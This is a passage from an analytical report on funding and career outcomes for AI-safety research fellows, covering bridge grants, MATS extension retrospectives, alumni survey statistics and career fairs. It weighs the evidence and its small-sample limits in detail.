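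The closure leaves a fellow who needs rent money in January without a funder that typically answered in a month, and neither successor can yet be relied on to answer as fast. BlueDot is now the obvious first place to apply.

### Are there too few organisations to hire them?

The new fund's founders also have a different idea of what the field needs. "What's scarce is organizations," EA Funds writes in its launch announcement, arguing that money is useful only when somebody can hire people and run projects with it. The field has plenty of fellowships, courses and grants for learning new skills, but much less that helps new organisations start. EA Funds expects far more money to arrive soon, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. It also thinks more people would found organisations if trying cost them less, since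 a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

The number of fellows supports this view. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. All of BlueDot's career transition grants to date would cover about 4% of them. In a discussion about starting more fellowships on *tilmanr's shortform*, one commenter objected that paid positions were still the bottleneck, even if it would be good for many more people to work on AI safety.

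If that is right, bridge grants have a serious weakness. With twenty fellows competing for five jobs, for example, grants may change which five get hired and may improve the work employers get, but the other fifteen spend longer looking for a job. Grants would increase the number of people employed only where an employer would otherwise have left a post empty, or where a recipient starts an organisation that hires others.

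Those who defend spending on individuals have a different view of what is in short supply. *The Bridge*, an earlier BlueDot page, says the biggest bottleneck is "getting the right people to go all-in", not ideas or funding. On this view, some people who would be excellent at safety work are stuck in other careers because they lack the money to leave. That may be true of an engineer with a mortgage, but it is less obviously true of a fellow, who has already left their previous career.

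*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, in which Coefficient Giving staff asked a few hundred people what had influenced their careers. The respondents were working on reducing catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and included employees of AI companies and staff of important safety organisations. Such surveys can show which programmes and grants successful people remember as important, but not how often the same support failed to lead to a career in the field, because people who left had little chance of being asked.

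A third diagnosis weakens the case for both new organisations and bridge grants. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* summarises 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concludes that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors. If so, new organisations would compete for the same few supervisors. Bridge grants don't provide supervision either, and a junior researcher working alone for six months is unlikely to become the senior researcher employers need.

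People also disagree about whether funders have enough staff. In its recruitment appeal *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects to move about $1 billion in AI grants from its main donor in 2026. Giving that away in grants of BlueDot's average size would take nearly 16,000 decisions, so a large funder has reason to prefer organisations. Parikh doubts that the main shortage is time to evaluate grants. He thinks noticing neglected ideas matters more, and that people who do research or run organisations are better placed to do this than full-time grantmakers.

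Funders could afford bridge grants. Giving the average BlueDot grant to a tenth of the fellows who finish in 2026 would cost $13 million to $16 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI from that one donor. But funders would need staff to choose recipients, and a reason to think that jobs would exist when the money ran out.

The two sides differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. The new fund still accepts individuals, and BlueDot also has a scheme for starting organisations, which has made 19 grants so far. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund themselves often preferred applicants to take jobs rather than grants. Joseph Bloom, for example, asked for money to study how a type of AI model works internally. Thomas Larsen, one of the managers, encouraged him to apply to safety organisations because he thought people were generally more productive there.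 But Larsen expected those organisations to turn Bloom down because the jobs were so competitive, so he recommended a grant of $50,000 for six months in case they did.

Larsen's reasoning suggests that bridge grants are easiest to justify for fellows with a nearly finished paper. Three months' pay could let them finish it, which is useful even if no job follows immediately. The case is weaker for fellows who have finished their project and are waiting for vacancies.

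### What the records leave out

Funders' records are good evidence of who received money, but they have gaps. Only seven entries for March and April 2024 in the Long-Term Future Fund's table mention MATS, though the fund supported thirty extension fellows. Other grants are probably listed under descriptions that don't name the programme, and some may have come later. About a quarter of the fund's grantees in 2023-24 asked for anonymity or for no public report. A fellow's support can also be spread over several records. For an earlier MATS extension in London, Open Philanthropy paid $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI company, for offices and operations. A list of grants to individuals would not include that payment.

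Information about what happened to recipients is much harder to find. Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients, all of whom did well. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree and now tests AI models at the UK's AI Security Institute, while Rahman went on to two AI research organisations. But the funder chose these accounts, and none of them mentions a safety fellowship, so they are little help in judging bridge grants after fellowships. Programme staff have guessed that most recipients find paid positions within a year, but have not published figures to test this.

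Zhang and colleagues are more candid, and warn that the grants they describe at length are probably not typical. Their most impressive example is work on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside a language model. The fund supported several independent researchers doing this work, including Hoagy Cunningham, who received $35,923 in October 2023, partly to draft a paper during MATS. Zhang believes that Anthropic later hired some of these researchers, but nobody has established whether it would have hired them without the grants. A senior figure in the field also strongly disputed Zhang's account of the work's importance, arguing that Anthropic's own research at about the same time was much more valuable.

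Funders could publish better records. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a small grants programme in many fields. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers the grantees one by one and notes who sent no update, so readers can see how many outcomes are missing. BlueDot already collects final reports and could publish something similar without naming anyone.

The largest gap in funders' records is what happened to refused applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down 666 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, and its report does not cover what those applicants did next. Some missed out only because money was short that year, and would have been funded in early 2022. They would make a far better comparison group than fellows who never applied, if the fund's managers still have the applications and could trace the applicants.

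## One extension cohort followed for five months

MATS has followed some of its fellows further than the funders did. Its staff questioned participants in the April to July 2024 extension twice, the second time about five months after it ended, and published the answers in *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. This seems to be the most detailed public account of what people did after an extension phase.

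It is a record of 2024, when the extension lasted four months and fellows needed outside grants to join it. MATS doesn't seem to have published a retrospective on any later extension. The closest it comes is a claim in its 2026 advert for extension managers that fellows typically finish with a paper at a major machine-learning conference and their next career step secured. MATS gives no numbers for this claim, and it counts money for independent research and "continuing into further research" as next steps, so almost any outcome except unemployment would qualify. The new managers' duties include surveying fellows and tracking their outcomes, which suggests that MATS has newer figures it hasn't published. A 2025 survey of all alumni can't fill the gap, because only four respondents had this extension as their most recent cohort.

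Towards the end of the extension, 16 of the 36 fellows answered a survey about their career plans. Most of the 16 were based in London, but almost half the cohort was remote, so the survey is weak evidence of what remote fellows wanted. About five months later, 18 fellows gave interviews and answered a second survey. Staff added their own observations. MATS doesn't break down the later outcomes by location.

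This is also a self-evaluation. The main author, Henning Bartsch, is a research manager in London and now leads the extension, according to MATS. He and his colleagues are still frank about failures, and those admissions deserve more weight than the praise because MATS had no reason to exaggerate them.

### What 18 fellows were doing in December

MATS gives the outcomes as percentages. Converted back into people, they seem to describe the 18 respondents like this:

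| Situation in early December 2024 | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Job at an established organisation | 3 | 17% |
| Co-founded a safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 1 | 6% |
| No paid work | 3 | 17% |

Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and another four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. At most four of the eleven, including the co-founder, could have been at an organisation, so at least seven were independent researchers or PhD students.

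The placement rate depends heavily on what counts as a placement. If independent research and PhDs both count, 15 of the 18 fellows had one (83%). Excluding independent research leaves nine (50%), and excluding PhDs as well leaves five (28%). The 83% figure assumes that all six independent researchers had a grant, which MATS doesn't confirm.

Independent research isn't necessarily a step up from where fellows started, either. At the start of the main phase, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked the same cohort what they would have been doing that winter without MATS (*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*); 24% said independent safety research without a mentor, and another 13% said independent research with one. Fellows' research was presumably better after six months at MATS, and they had more to show a funder. But someone who would have been an independent researcher in January and was one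 in December hasn't obviously moved closer to a job.

The record on research is stronger. About 75% of the extension fellows had released their work as a paper, blog post or codebase, and around half had a peer-reviewed paper. At the end of the main phase, more than 60% of the cohort still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in safety, more than named any other obstacle.

### Where the figures disagree

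"Somewhere around half" is vague because MATS gives two figures. In its summary, MATS reports that 57% of those who released their research had it accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the cohort (0.75 × 0.57), or about 15 people. Later in the report, it says that 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper, which would be 20 or 21 people.

The summary and the longer discussion also differ on how many fellows had jobs. The summary puts 6% at technical safety organisations, while the discussion puts about 17% at established organisations. Both could be right if one of three people was at a safety organisation and the other two were at other kinds of employer. One fellow did take a technical job unrelated to safety at a leading AI company. The table uses the larger figure because it brings the total to exactly 18, while the smaller one leaves two people unaccounted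 for.

MATS also writes in one place that only 17% were not working on safety, the same share as had no paid work. Either the fellow building skills in industry was also doing some safety work on the side, or the count is wrong.

The length of the follow-up appears as both three months and five. The extension ended on 25 July and the data date from early December, so the follow-up lasted about four and a half months, and "three" looks like a mistake.

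These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but anyone quoting a percentage from the retrospective should check which group it covers, especially since each person accounts for almost six percentage points.

### First choices and outcomes

Joining an existing safety organisation was the first choice of about seven of the 16 fellows in the first survey and the second choice of about nine. MATS defined this category loosely, including general engineering jobs and work on making AI more capable. Fellows' median rating of their certainty about their plans was 6.5 out of 10. Roughly half gave 7 or more, and the others gave between 3 and 6.

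MATS could compare plans with outcomes for only some people, and found four clear matches:

- One fellow wanted to start an organisation and co-founded Decode Research.
- Two had put academia first and entered or continued a PhD.
- One joined a safety organisation as planned, and thought this "probably only happened because of MATS".

The four matches don't give a success rate, because MATS doesn't state how many people answered both surveys. The PhDs are also weaker evidence that the extension helped, since a student who carried out their plan by returning to a doctorate already under way would probably have done so without it.

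Fellows had the least success in joining frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Most aimed to join one, according to MATS, and several tried, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join one and did. The closest was the fellow with the non-safety job at such a company. At least one person who had hoped to join a frontier lab had no paid work in December, as did at least one who had hoped to join a safety organisation.

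In about mid-February, mentors thought that 41% of the fellows they assessed could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. The follow-up came about ten months into that year. The mentors were probably too optimistic, although they were judging potential and the follow-up missed half the extension cohort. So few failures are also weak evidence about the odds. If eight fellows had applied and each had a 20% chance, all eight would fail about 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

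At least 60% of fellows in the first survey worried that their limited experience stood in their way, and cited lab adverts that ask for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. An extension helps someone finish a paper, but four months of research doesn't provide the years of engineering experience these adverts ask for. MATS concedes that its programme doesn't seem to address this worry fully.

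Between 30% and 50% brought up visas and the shortage of openings outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and a similar share brought up money. A few wondered whether to wait for a particular vacancy at a lab, or whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option. Most of those considering independent research, which later turned out to be the most common outcome, were concerned about how unstable it is.

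### How much can 18 answers show?

Three people out of 18 without paid work is 16.7%, but a sample this small is compatible with very different underlying rates. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples, gives the range as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed share (3/18), *n* is the number of answers (18) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is roughly 6% to 39%. The same calculation for the 61% in full-time safety work gives 39% to 80%.

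These ranges treat the respondents as a random sample of all the people who might go through such an extension. For the 36 people who did, the uncertainty is smaller, because half of them answered. If the respondents were a random half, between 3 and 12 of the 36 (8% to 33%) had no paid work.

The 18 fellows who replied probably weren't a random half of the cohort, since fellows chose whether to reply. The number unemployed could be anywhere from 3 of the 36 (8%), if everyone who didn't reply had paid work, to 21 (58%), if none of them did.

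The upper end is hard to believe. MATS writes that the answers agreed strongly with what its staff had observed and heard informally from alumni, and staff would surely have noticed if more than half the cohort was out of work. They could still have missed a moderate error in either direction. Unemployed fellows may prefer not to discuss their situation, but they also have more time for an interview and more reason to stay in touch with MATS.

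### More time, and a weekly meeting

Fellows mostly valued the extension for the extra time. The main phase had been full of talks, events and new ideas, and in the extension they could run the remaining experiments and write up the results. The deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, was 22 May 2024, almost ten weeks after the main phase ended. Fellows who continued therefore had about twice as long to produce a paper as the main phase alone allowed. Sara Price, one of the fellows, called the extension "actually the most valuable part of MATS" because she could explore independently and work with people outside her mentor's group.

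This mechanism is plausible, but the fellows may not all have used the time well. None dropped out. A third produced less than they had aimed to, a third met their goals and a third exceeded them.

They also valued research management. MATS had previously offered optional coaching on matters such as productivity. Rocket and colleagues describe how a staff member in London and the mentor Ethan Perez tried support focused more closely on the research during the autumn 2023 extension. Each of Perez's fellows had a compulsory weekly meeting about the project's progress, obstacles and computing needs, and any feedback for him. The research manager then sent Perez a summary. He found that the summaries gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins, and MATS made research management its standard model.

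By the 2024 extension, London had the equivalent of two full-time research managers, who met fellows weekly and helped them prepare papers for conferences. Fellows said the managers helped them set priorities, keep to plans and get on with mentors, and gave them emotional support. They found this support more useful than in the main phase, largely because it made up for their mentors being less involved.

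MATS published no numerical ratings of research management in the extension. In the main phase, the median fellow thought research management was worth $1,000, had raised their output by 10% and added ten productive hours over ten weeks. Ten hours is only 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, so if both estimates are right, most of the gain came from spending time on better things. But these estimates are guesses by fellows who liked their research managers, so they are better evidence of satisfaction than of productivity.

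### Isolation and missing backup plans

The freedom left some fellows feeling isolated or missing the energy of working alongside the whole cohort, and some struggled with motivation. They advised later fellows to find collaborators early, visit London or Berkeley if working remotely, and plan for times when their mentor is absent. Some junior fellows had little experience working with managers and were unsure how to make the best use of a research manager. In one case, new fellows set out to extend an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person, and an introduction could have saved them several weeks.

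Career planning was the largest gap. Research managers might encourage fellows to think about it, but there was no organised process, and MATS thinks this may explain some of the uncertainty in the first survey. MATS found three common reasons why fellows ended up without work: they had few backup plans, struggled to move from a supervised research programme into industry, or lacked skills and experience.

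MATS called the unemployment "a partial failure of our offboarding processes", meaning the way it prepares people to leave. It also blamed the shortage of safety jobs and said that it couldn't guarantee anyone a position. It proposed to

- identify fellows at risk early, for example those with visa problems, technical gaps or few plans
- hold regular career coaching sessions throughout the extension, with backup options worked out in detail
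- help fellows prepare for job applications and build missing skills
- match them with collaborators and set up peer groups for alumni
- add soft deadlines tied to conferences, and more group discussions, especially for remote fellows.

Neither coaching nor bridge grants can create vacancies. Backup plans are more promising because they direct fellows to different openings, such as ordinary engineering jobs or doctorates, but fellows have to make them early. American PhD programmes mostly take applications around December for the following autumn, so a fellow who chooses a doctorate when the extension ends in July has to wait more than a year to start.

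Alumni also asked for mentoring, research management and coaching to continue after the extension. MATS was unsure this would be worth the cost and expected more from its other proposals. That ranking seems questionable for the three people without work, who needed help in the autumn, when they no longer had a research manager.

MATS has since carried out some of its plans, or at least hired people to do so. Research managers now have to help fellows plan their careers, according to MATS's job description *Research Manager*. MATS's late-2026 staff list includes more than 25 research managers, at least eight of them in London. Research managers also look after fellows in the main phase, and extension cohorts have doubled in size, so each fellow has gained less attention than these numbers suggest. Without a second retrospective, nobody outside MATS can tell whether fewer fellows now end up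 unemployed.

### The 27 fellows left out

The retrospective covers only people who got an extension. MATS doesn't report what the other 27 members of the cohort were doing in December 2024.

This matters more than the small sample. If half of those 27 people had no paid work, the extension would look valuable, although some of the difference would reflect the mentors' endorsements and outside grants that fellows needed to get in. If the figure was 17%, as it was among the extension fellows who replied, the extension might have made no difference to employment, or it might have helped people who would otherwise have done worse than average. The unsupported group could even have had a higher employment rate, because some fellows may well have skipped the extension when they already had a job.

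The retrospective establishes very little about employment in the main-phase cohort as a whole. Of the 63 people, three are known to have had no paid work and 15 are known to have had some other outcome. The outcomes of the other 45 are unknown, so the unemployment rate could have been anywhere from 5% to 76%.

The most useful people to ask would be the applicants who narrowly missed a place, because they wanted the same thing and nearly got it. MATS already had a research plan from each of them. Rocket and colleagues record that 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for extension money and 30 received it, so 12 were unsuccessful. MATS would have learned more about what its extension achieved by sending those 12 a short email in December 2024 than by hearing from the remaining 18 participants.

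## What alumni report in surveys

MATS also surveyed alumni of all its cohorts, including people who left without an extension, in 2024 and in the third quarter of 2025. The 2024 survey has a full public report, but it covers the programme's early years. The 2025 survey is more useful here because its answers can be split into fellows with and without an extension. MATS doesn't seem to have published a report on it, but *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of admissions dated 10 May, includes its results.

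### What the 78% counts

In the first half of 2024, 72 MATS alumni answered a survey, or 46% of those from the first four cohorts (winter 2021-22 to summer 2023). MATS reported that 78% of the respondents were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

The 78% figure combines two groups. About 35 people (49%) chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control", and about 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently. MATS doesn't report how many of the 21 had grants and how many were living on savings. 78% is a fair placement rate for safety work if all of them had grants. Excluding independent research lowers the rate to 49%, which still counts interns alongside permanent staff. Some respondents were doctoral students, and it is unclear which category they chose.

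Not all respondents wanted to do independent research. One had been applying for years to any safety position that fitted their constraints, and now found short-term grants too stressful.

More than half of the alumni didn't answer. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 or so people did, to 90%, if all of them did. For the narrower 49% figure, the range is 22% to 76%. The true shares are unlikely to be near either end, but both headline figures are probably too high, because alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a form about it. MATS at least publishes enough data for this calculation. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes and found that only two published the response rate behind their claims.

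With so few respondents, a handful of people can also change a result. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents, or five people, worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. It later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person, because two of the five hadn't finished the programme before the survey's cut-off and another two had answered only in September. Including the two late answers, which MATS still listed, would give 4.1%, or three people. Two of those three worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, at Anthropic.

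### How many found jobs

Since MATS, 54% of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. MATS doesn't state how many gave details, but it was at most 39, so at most 25 people (35% of all respondents) reported accepting an offer.

The 54% isn't a success rate either, because the other 46% includes both people who never applied and people whom employers rejected at the first stage. A departing fellow would want to know how many were in the second group.

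Only 8% thought MATS had contributed nothing to their progress with employers. About half said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise. But these answers are about MATS as a whole. MATS did not report them separately for people who had an extension, so they can't show whether the extension helped beyond what the main phase did.

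### Would the paper have happened anyway?

By 2024, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers share their work. Asked about the programme's effect, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Since only 68% had published, this is presumably 78% of those with a publication, about 38 out of 49. (The match with the 78% working on alignment is a coincidence.)

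Thomas-Walters objects that MATS combined two very different answers, that a paper "possibly" would not have happened and that it "probably" would not have. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance that there would have been no paper, and "probably" means 75%. If all 38 people chose "possibly", MATS was responsible for about 20% of the publications (0.78 × 0.25), and if all chose "probably", about 59% (0.78 × 0.75). MATS must have the separate counts, and publishing them would narrow this range considerably.

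For 10% of alumni, MATS brought the publication forward by more than six months, and for 14% by one to six months. Respondents could choose several answers. One person who had organised two conferences answered that they probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. Perhaps the answers differed between the two conferences.

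The written answers about new organisations are easier to interpret. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, thought that a similar research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. MATS published both answers, and the second is more informative because the founder estimated how much the work would have been delayed.

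Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2020), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, tested whether people are good at making such estimates, using data from a large American job training programme. An experiment had already measured the programme's effects by comparing people who were offered training with similar people who weren't. Participants' opinions of whether the training had helped were unrelated to these effects, but were related to how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the programme.

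MATS alumni face the same difficulty as job trainees, though AI researchers differ from them in many ways. A fellow now at Anthropic will naturally connect the job to the fellowship, while one who is still unemployed may give the programme too little credit. Smith and colleagues later extended their work to two more American programmes in a book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, because managers who can't afford an experiment often rely on participants' opinions.

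Thomas-Walters points to another answer, in which 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway. That is plausible, but being willing to work unpaid with a good mentor for a couple of months doesn't show that someone could have found a mentor elsewhere. It is also weak evidence about the need for bridge grants, because someone with enough savings for ten weeks may not have enough for another six months. Alumni also answered after the program, when they already knew whether they had enjoyed it.

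Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to ensure that every hire is someone who would not otherwise have entered the field. If so, alumni's estimates of the months saved matter more than the 78%. These estimates are still guesses, though a delay is easier to estimate when a fellow had a definite alternative, such as another year of a doctorate.

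Alumni are more reliable about things they saw firsthand, such as whether a paper began as a MATS project or who introduced them to a co-author. They can also report harm. One former machine-learning engineer thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, which matters because many extension fellows later worried about their lack of engineering experience. Another respondent found MATS slightly negative overall because it made them feel they had no place in the field. The survey therefore reached some dissatisfied alumni, but it can't show how many others didn't respond.

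### With and without an extension

In 2025, 123 alumni answered MATS's survey. The admissions analysis covers 106 of them, from the fourth cohort onwards, and labels each with their latest cohort, such as 7.0 or 7.1.

The labels ending in .1 are extension phases. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* calls that extension "MATS 5.1" and the one before it 4.1. The counts in MATS's separate record of alumni publications are also consistent with this. It lists 21 people under 8.0 and 75 under 8.1, for a total of 96, almost the whole summer 2025 cohort of 98. On this reading, 78% of those 96 people had an extension.

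The table makes a comparison that MATS itself doesn't. It shows how many people in each group had at least one publication, first according to the survey and then according to MATS's own record. The record comes from *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another part of the same analysis. The survey counts are calculated from rounded percentages.

| Cohort | Survey, no extension | Survey, extension | MATS's record, no extension | MATS's record, extension |
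|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023-24) | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 7 of 11 | 10 of 12 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| 7 (winter 2024-25) | 7 of 10 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 6 of 15 | 6 of 18 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |
| All four | 26 of 42 (62%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 69 of 116 (59%) | 134 of 179 (75%) |

In the survey, people with and without an extension had almost the same results. Similar shares also reported papers at top conferences: 35% of those with an extension (19 of 54) and 31% of those without one (13 of 42).

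These samples are too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The usual 95% confidence interval for a difference between two proportions is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For publications, the range is from 17 percentage points in favour of people without an extension to 22 points in favour of those with one.

The survey's timing also puts the extension fellows at a disadvantage. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, that cohort's main phase ended with a symposium on 22 August, and extensions typically begin about two weeks later. The survey quarter ended on 30 September, so the 18 respondents labelled 8.1 had spent less than four weeks on their extension, if they had started at all. Twelve of the cohort's 33 respondents nevertheless reported a publication after MATS, so some of them probably counted earlier work. Fellows from the seventh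 cohort may well have spent most of the time since their main phase on their extension.

If the eighth cohort is excluded, the figures become 20 of 27 (74%) for alumni without an extension and 29 of 36 (81%) for alumni with one. For top conferences, the shares become 41% and 42%.

The two groups also differed before any extension began. MATS selected fellows for extensions based on mentors' endorsements and research plans, and still did so for the eighth cohort. This should favour fellows who were going to publish anyway, but those who had already finished a paper had less need to apply. Others left for jobs at companies that don't publish much of their research, so some fellows may have no paper because they found a job.

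MATS also lists repeat participants under their latest cohort, so someone who had an extension in 2024 and returned for another main phase could appear in the group without an extension.

### Checking the answers against MATS's own record

MATS's publication record, which doesn't depend on alumni answering a survey, shows a clearer difference. In all four cohorts, a larger share of extension fellows had published. The overall gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 26. The average gap within each cohort is larger, about 20 points, because many extension fellows come from the most recent cohort and have had less time to publish. The sixth cohort stands out, with 31 of its 33 extension fellows having published. *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives their median as three publications, compared with one for the rest of that cohort.

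Results from the summer 2025 cohort hint that extensions help fellows finish papers. When the extension had barely begun, 33% of its fellows reported a publication in the survey, compared with 40% of the others. By the following spring, after the extension fellows had received months of extra funding and support, MATS had recorded publications for 63% of them and 48% of the others.

The 15-point difference is only a hint that extensions help fellows publish, because the first pair of figures comes from 33 people and the second from 96, and the two sources may define a publication differently. Fellows also apply for an extension partly because they have promising work to finish, so more of their papers would have appeared later even without one. An extension probably helps with publishing, but these figures don't show how much of the difference it accounts for.

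The record also gives a rough idea of who answers surveys. If it is nearly complete, about a third of alumni from these four cohorts replied in 2025, compared with 46% in 2024. Respondents from the sixth and seventh cohorts look typical, since 74% reported a publication and MATS recorded one for 76% of everyone in those cohorts. In the fifth cohort, only about 20% replied. All ten respondents had published, compared with 65% of the people MATS tracked. If ten people were drawn at random from that tracked group, the chance that all of them had published would be less than 1%. Respondents may have counted blog posts that MATS didn't record, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the alumni who stay in touch longest seem to be those with the most to report.

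The record is also incomplete. It lists 25 extension fellows for the fifth cohort, although 36 took part. Some of the missing 11 may have returned for a later cohort.

### Funding and employment

In the 2025 survey, 16 of the 42 respondents without an extension (38%) reported funding after MATS, as did 24 of the 54 with one (44%). These figures don't distinguish bridge grants from money to start an organisation. The analysis also counts blank answers as no funding, so the true shares could be higher.

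The survey's figures on employers are unusable. The table lists all 18 people labelled 8.1 as being at a frontier lab and 94% as being at a safety organisation, even though they were only just starting their extension. It also contradicts the accompanying summary, which puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+". In the summary, alumni credited MATS's network and credentials more often than new skills, but the most common answer, from 32 people, was better research or technical skills.

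Kidd wrote in his reply to Thomas-Walters that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, which may clear some of this up.

MATS could already make the comparison above fairer by matching extension fellows with others who had similar earlier publication records and mentor ratings. This would remove at least part of the selection effect, and the 116 fellows without an extension are enough to make it worth trying. MATS holds mentors' ratings, research-plan scores and application data for several cohorts, and has found that the application data alone partly predict who will publish. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, its models correctly identified which one had published 72% to 78% of the time, though MATS warns that this is optimistic because it tested the models on the same people it had used to build them. In the two latest cohorts it modelled, the best single predictor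 was a fellow's earlier publication record.

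## Career fairs, introductions and mentor references

Fairs, introductions and references cost far less than an extension or a grant, and a fellow can benefit from them without either. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Only 13 mentioned one-to-one support from staff. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may be counted more than once.

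A connection could help a fellow get a job in three ways. The fellow might hear of a vacancy, an employer might trust the fellow because of who vouches for them, or someone the fellow has already worked for might hire them. Career fairs mainly help fellows hear of vacancies.

### Career fairs and office visits

MATS holds its fairs during the main phase. Twelve organisations came to the winter 2023-24 fair, about one for every five fellows. The previous summer's fair also had 12 exhibitors, but some were independent researchers, who presumably had few jobs to offer. Before the summer fair, 24 fellows answered a survey about which organisations they most wanted to meet. MATS left out Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and GovAI, which studies AI policy, because it knew of no representatives in Berkeley. All three had offices in Britain, where most of that cohort's extension fellows went next.

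In winter 2023-24, MATS fellows rated EA Global: Bay Area, an effective altruism conference that many of them chose to attend, above the career fair and the other networking events. MATS doesn't seem to have traced any jobs to a career fair.

Lab visits have mostly been meals at shared offices where several safety organisations work. Fellows were less happy with a lunch at FAR Labs, mainly because there were too many fellows for the number of people who worked there. They rated a dinner with Constellation's members about a point higher than the previous cohort had. MATS thinks this was because it held the dinner at Constellation instead of its own office, so fellows met more of the people who worked there. Crowding is probably a bigger problem now that a cohort has about 120 fellows.

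At the end of that winter's main phase, the median fellow knew five more professionals they could ask for career advice than at the start. That figure includes other fellows, so it overstates how many employers they met. Remote fellows gained fewer contacts, which suggests meeting people in person helped. The counts are also rough; for example, one fellow the previous summer reported 30 such contacts at the start and 20 at the end.

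SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), an online mentorship programme, holds a virtual career fair as part of its Demo Day. SPAR (2025) opened its May event to the public and presented more than 45 projects. For one Demo Day, SPAR scheduled an hour of project displays and an hour of short talks before a 90-minute fair with eight organisations, so employers could see participants' work before talking to them. By December 2025, SPAR had more than 90 projects to show.

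An online fair is especially useful to fellows who have had to leave the country. Some exhibitors mainly offer further training or funding, so a visitor might leave with a lead on a second fellowship instead of a job. The December fair included MATS, Constellation and Coefficient Giving, as well as METR, which tests what AI models can do.

### What alumni still wanted

In the 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% had met a mentor or adviser. Another 15% had made none of the connections the survey asked about. But 46% wanted more research collaborators, and 39%, about 28 people, wanted job recommendations. MATS noted that it had held a career fair in each of its past four programmes and concluded that it could do more.

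This is weaker evidence against career fairs than it looks, because only two of the four cohorts surveyed had a fair during their own programme. The four programmes with fairs ran from winter 2022-23 to summer 2024, while the survey covered participants from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Some of the 28 may also have had a job already and been thinking about the next one.

Alumni who asked for a "job recommendation" may have meant a tip about a vacancy or an endorsement to an employer. A fair or a mailing list can provide tips, but an endorsement has to come from someone who knows the fellow's work. MATS could find out which one alumni want by asking about each separately.

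### Introductions and placement staff

BlueDot offers introductions along with its career transition grants. It promised "warm intros to relevant people in the field" on an earlier version of its page, but now says only that it "may" introduce grantees to people who can offer feedback, expertise or opportunities, where this would be useful and it is able to help. The new wording is more realistic, but it makes introductions a poor reason to choose the grant.

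Constellation has staff for this work. Its job advert *Talent Mobilization Lead*, which offers roughly $130,000 to $200,000 a year, describes someone who spots promising people, advises them on career moves and matches them with employers. The job includes "warm handoffs", in which the staff member personally introduces a candidate to an organisation that is hiring. Astra fellows can use this help, but Constellation expects many of them to join organisations that already take part in Astra, and describes introductions across its wider network mainly as help for the others.

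Constellation also runs the Generator Residency with Kairos, an organisation that trains people for the field. The residency is for generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff and chiefs of staff. Its first cohort of 27 people came to Berkeley for about three months in summer 2026. The organisers help residents look for jobs during and after the programme, and hope to place most of those who want a full-time role in one within 12 months. That deadline falls in August 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

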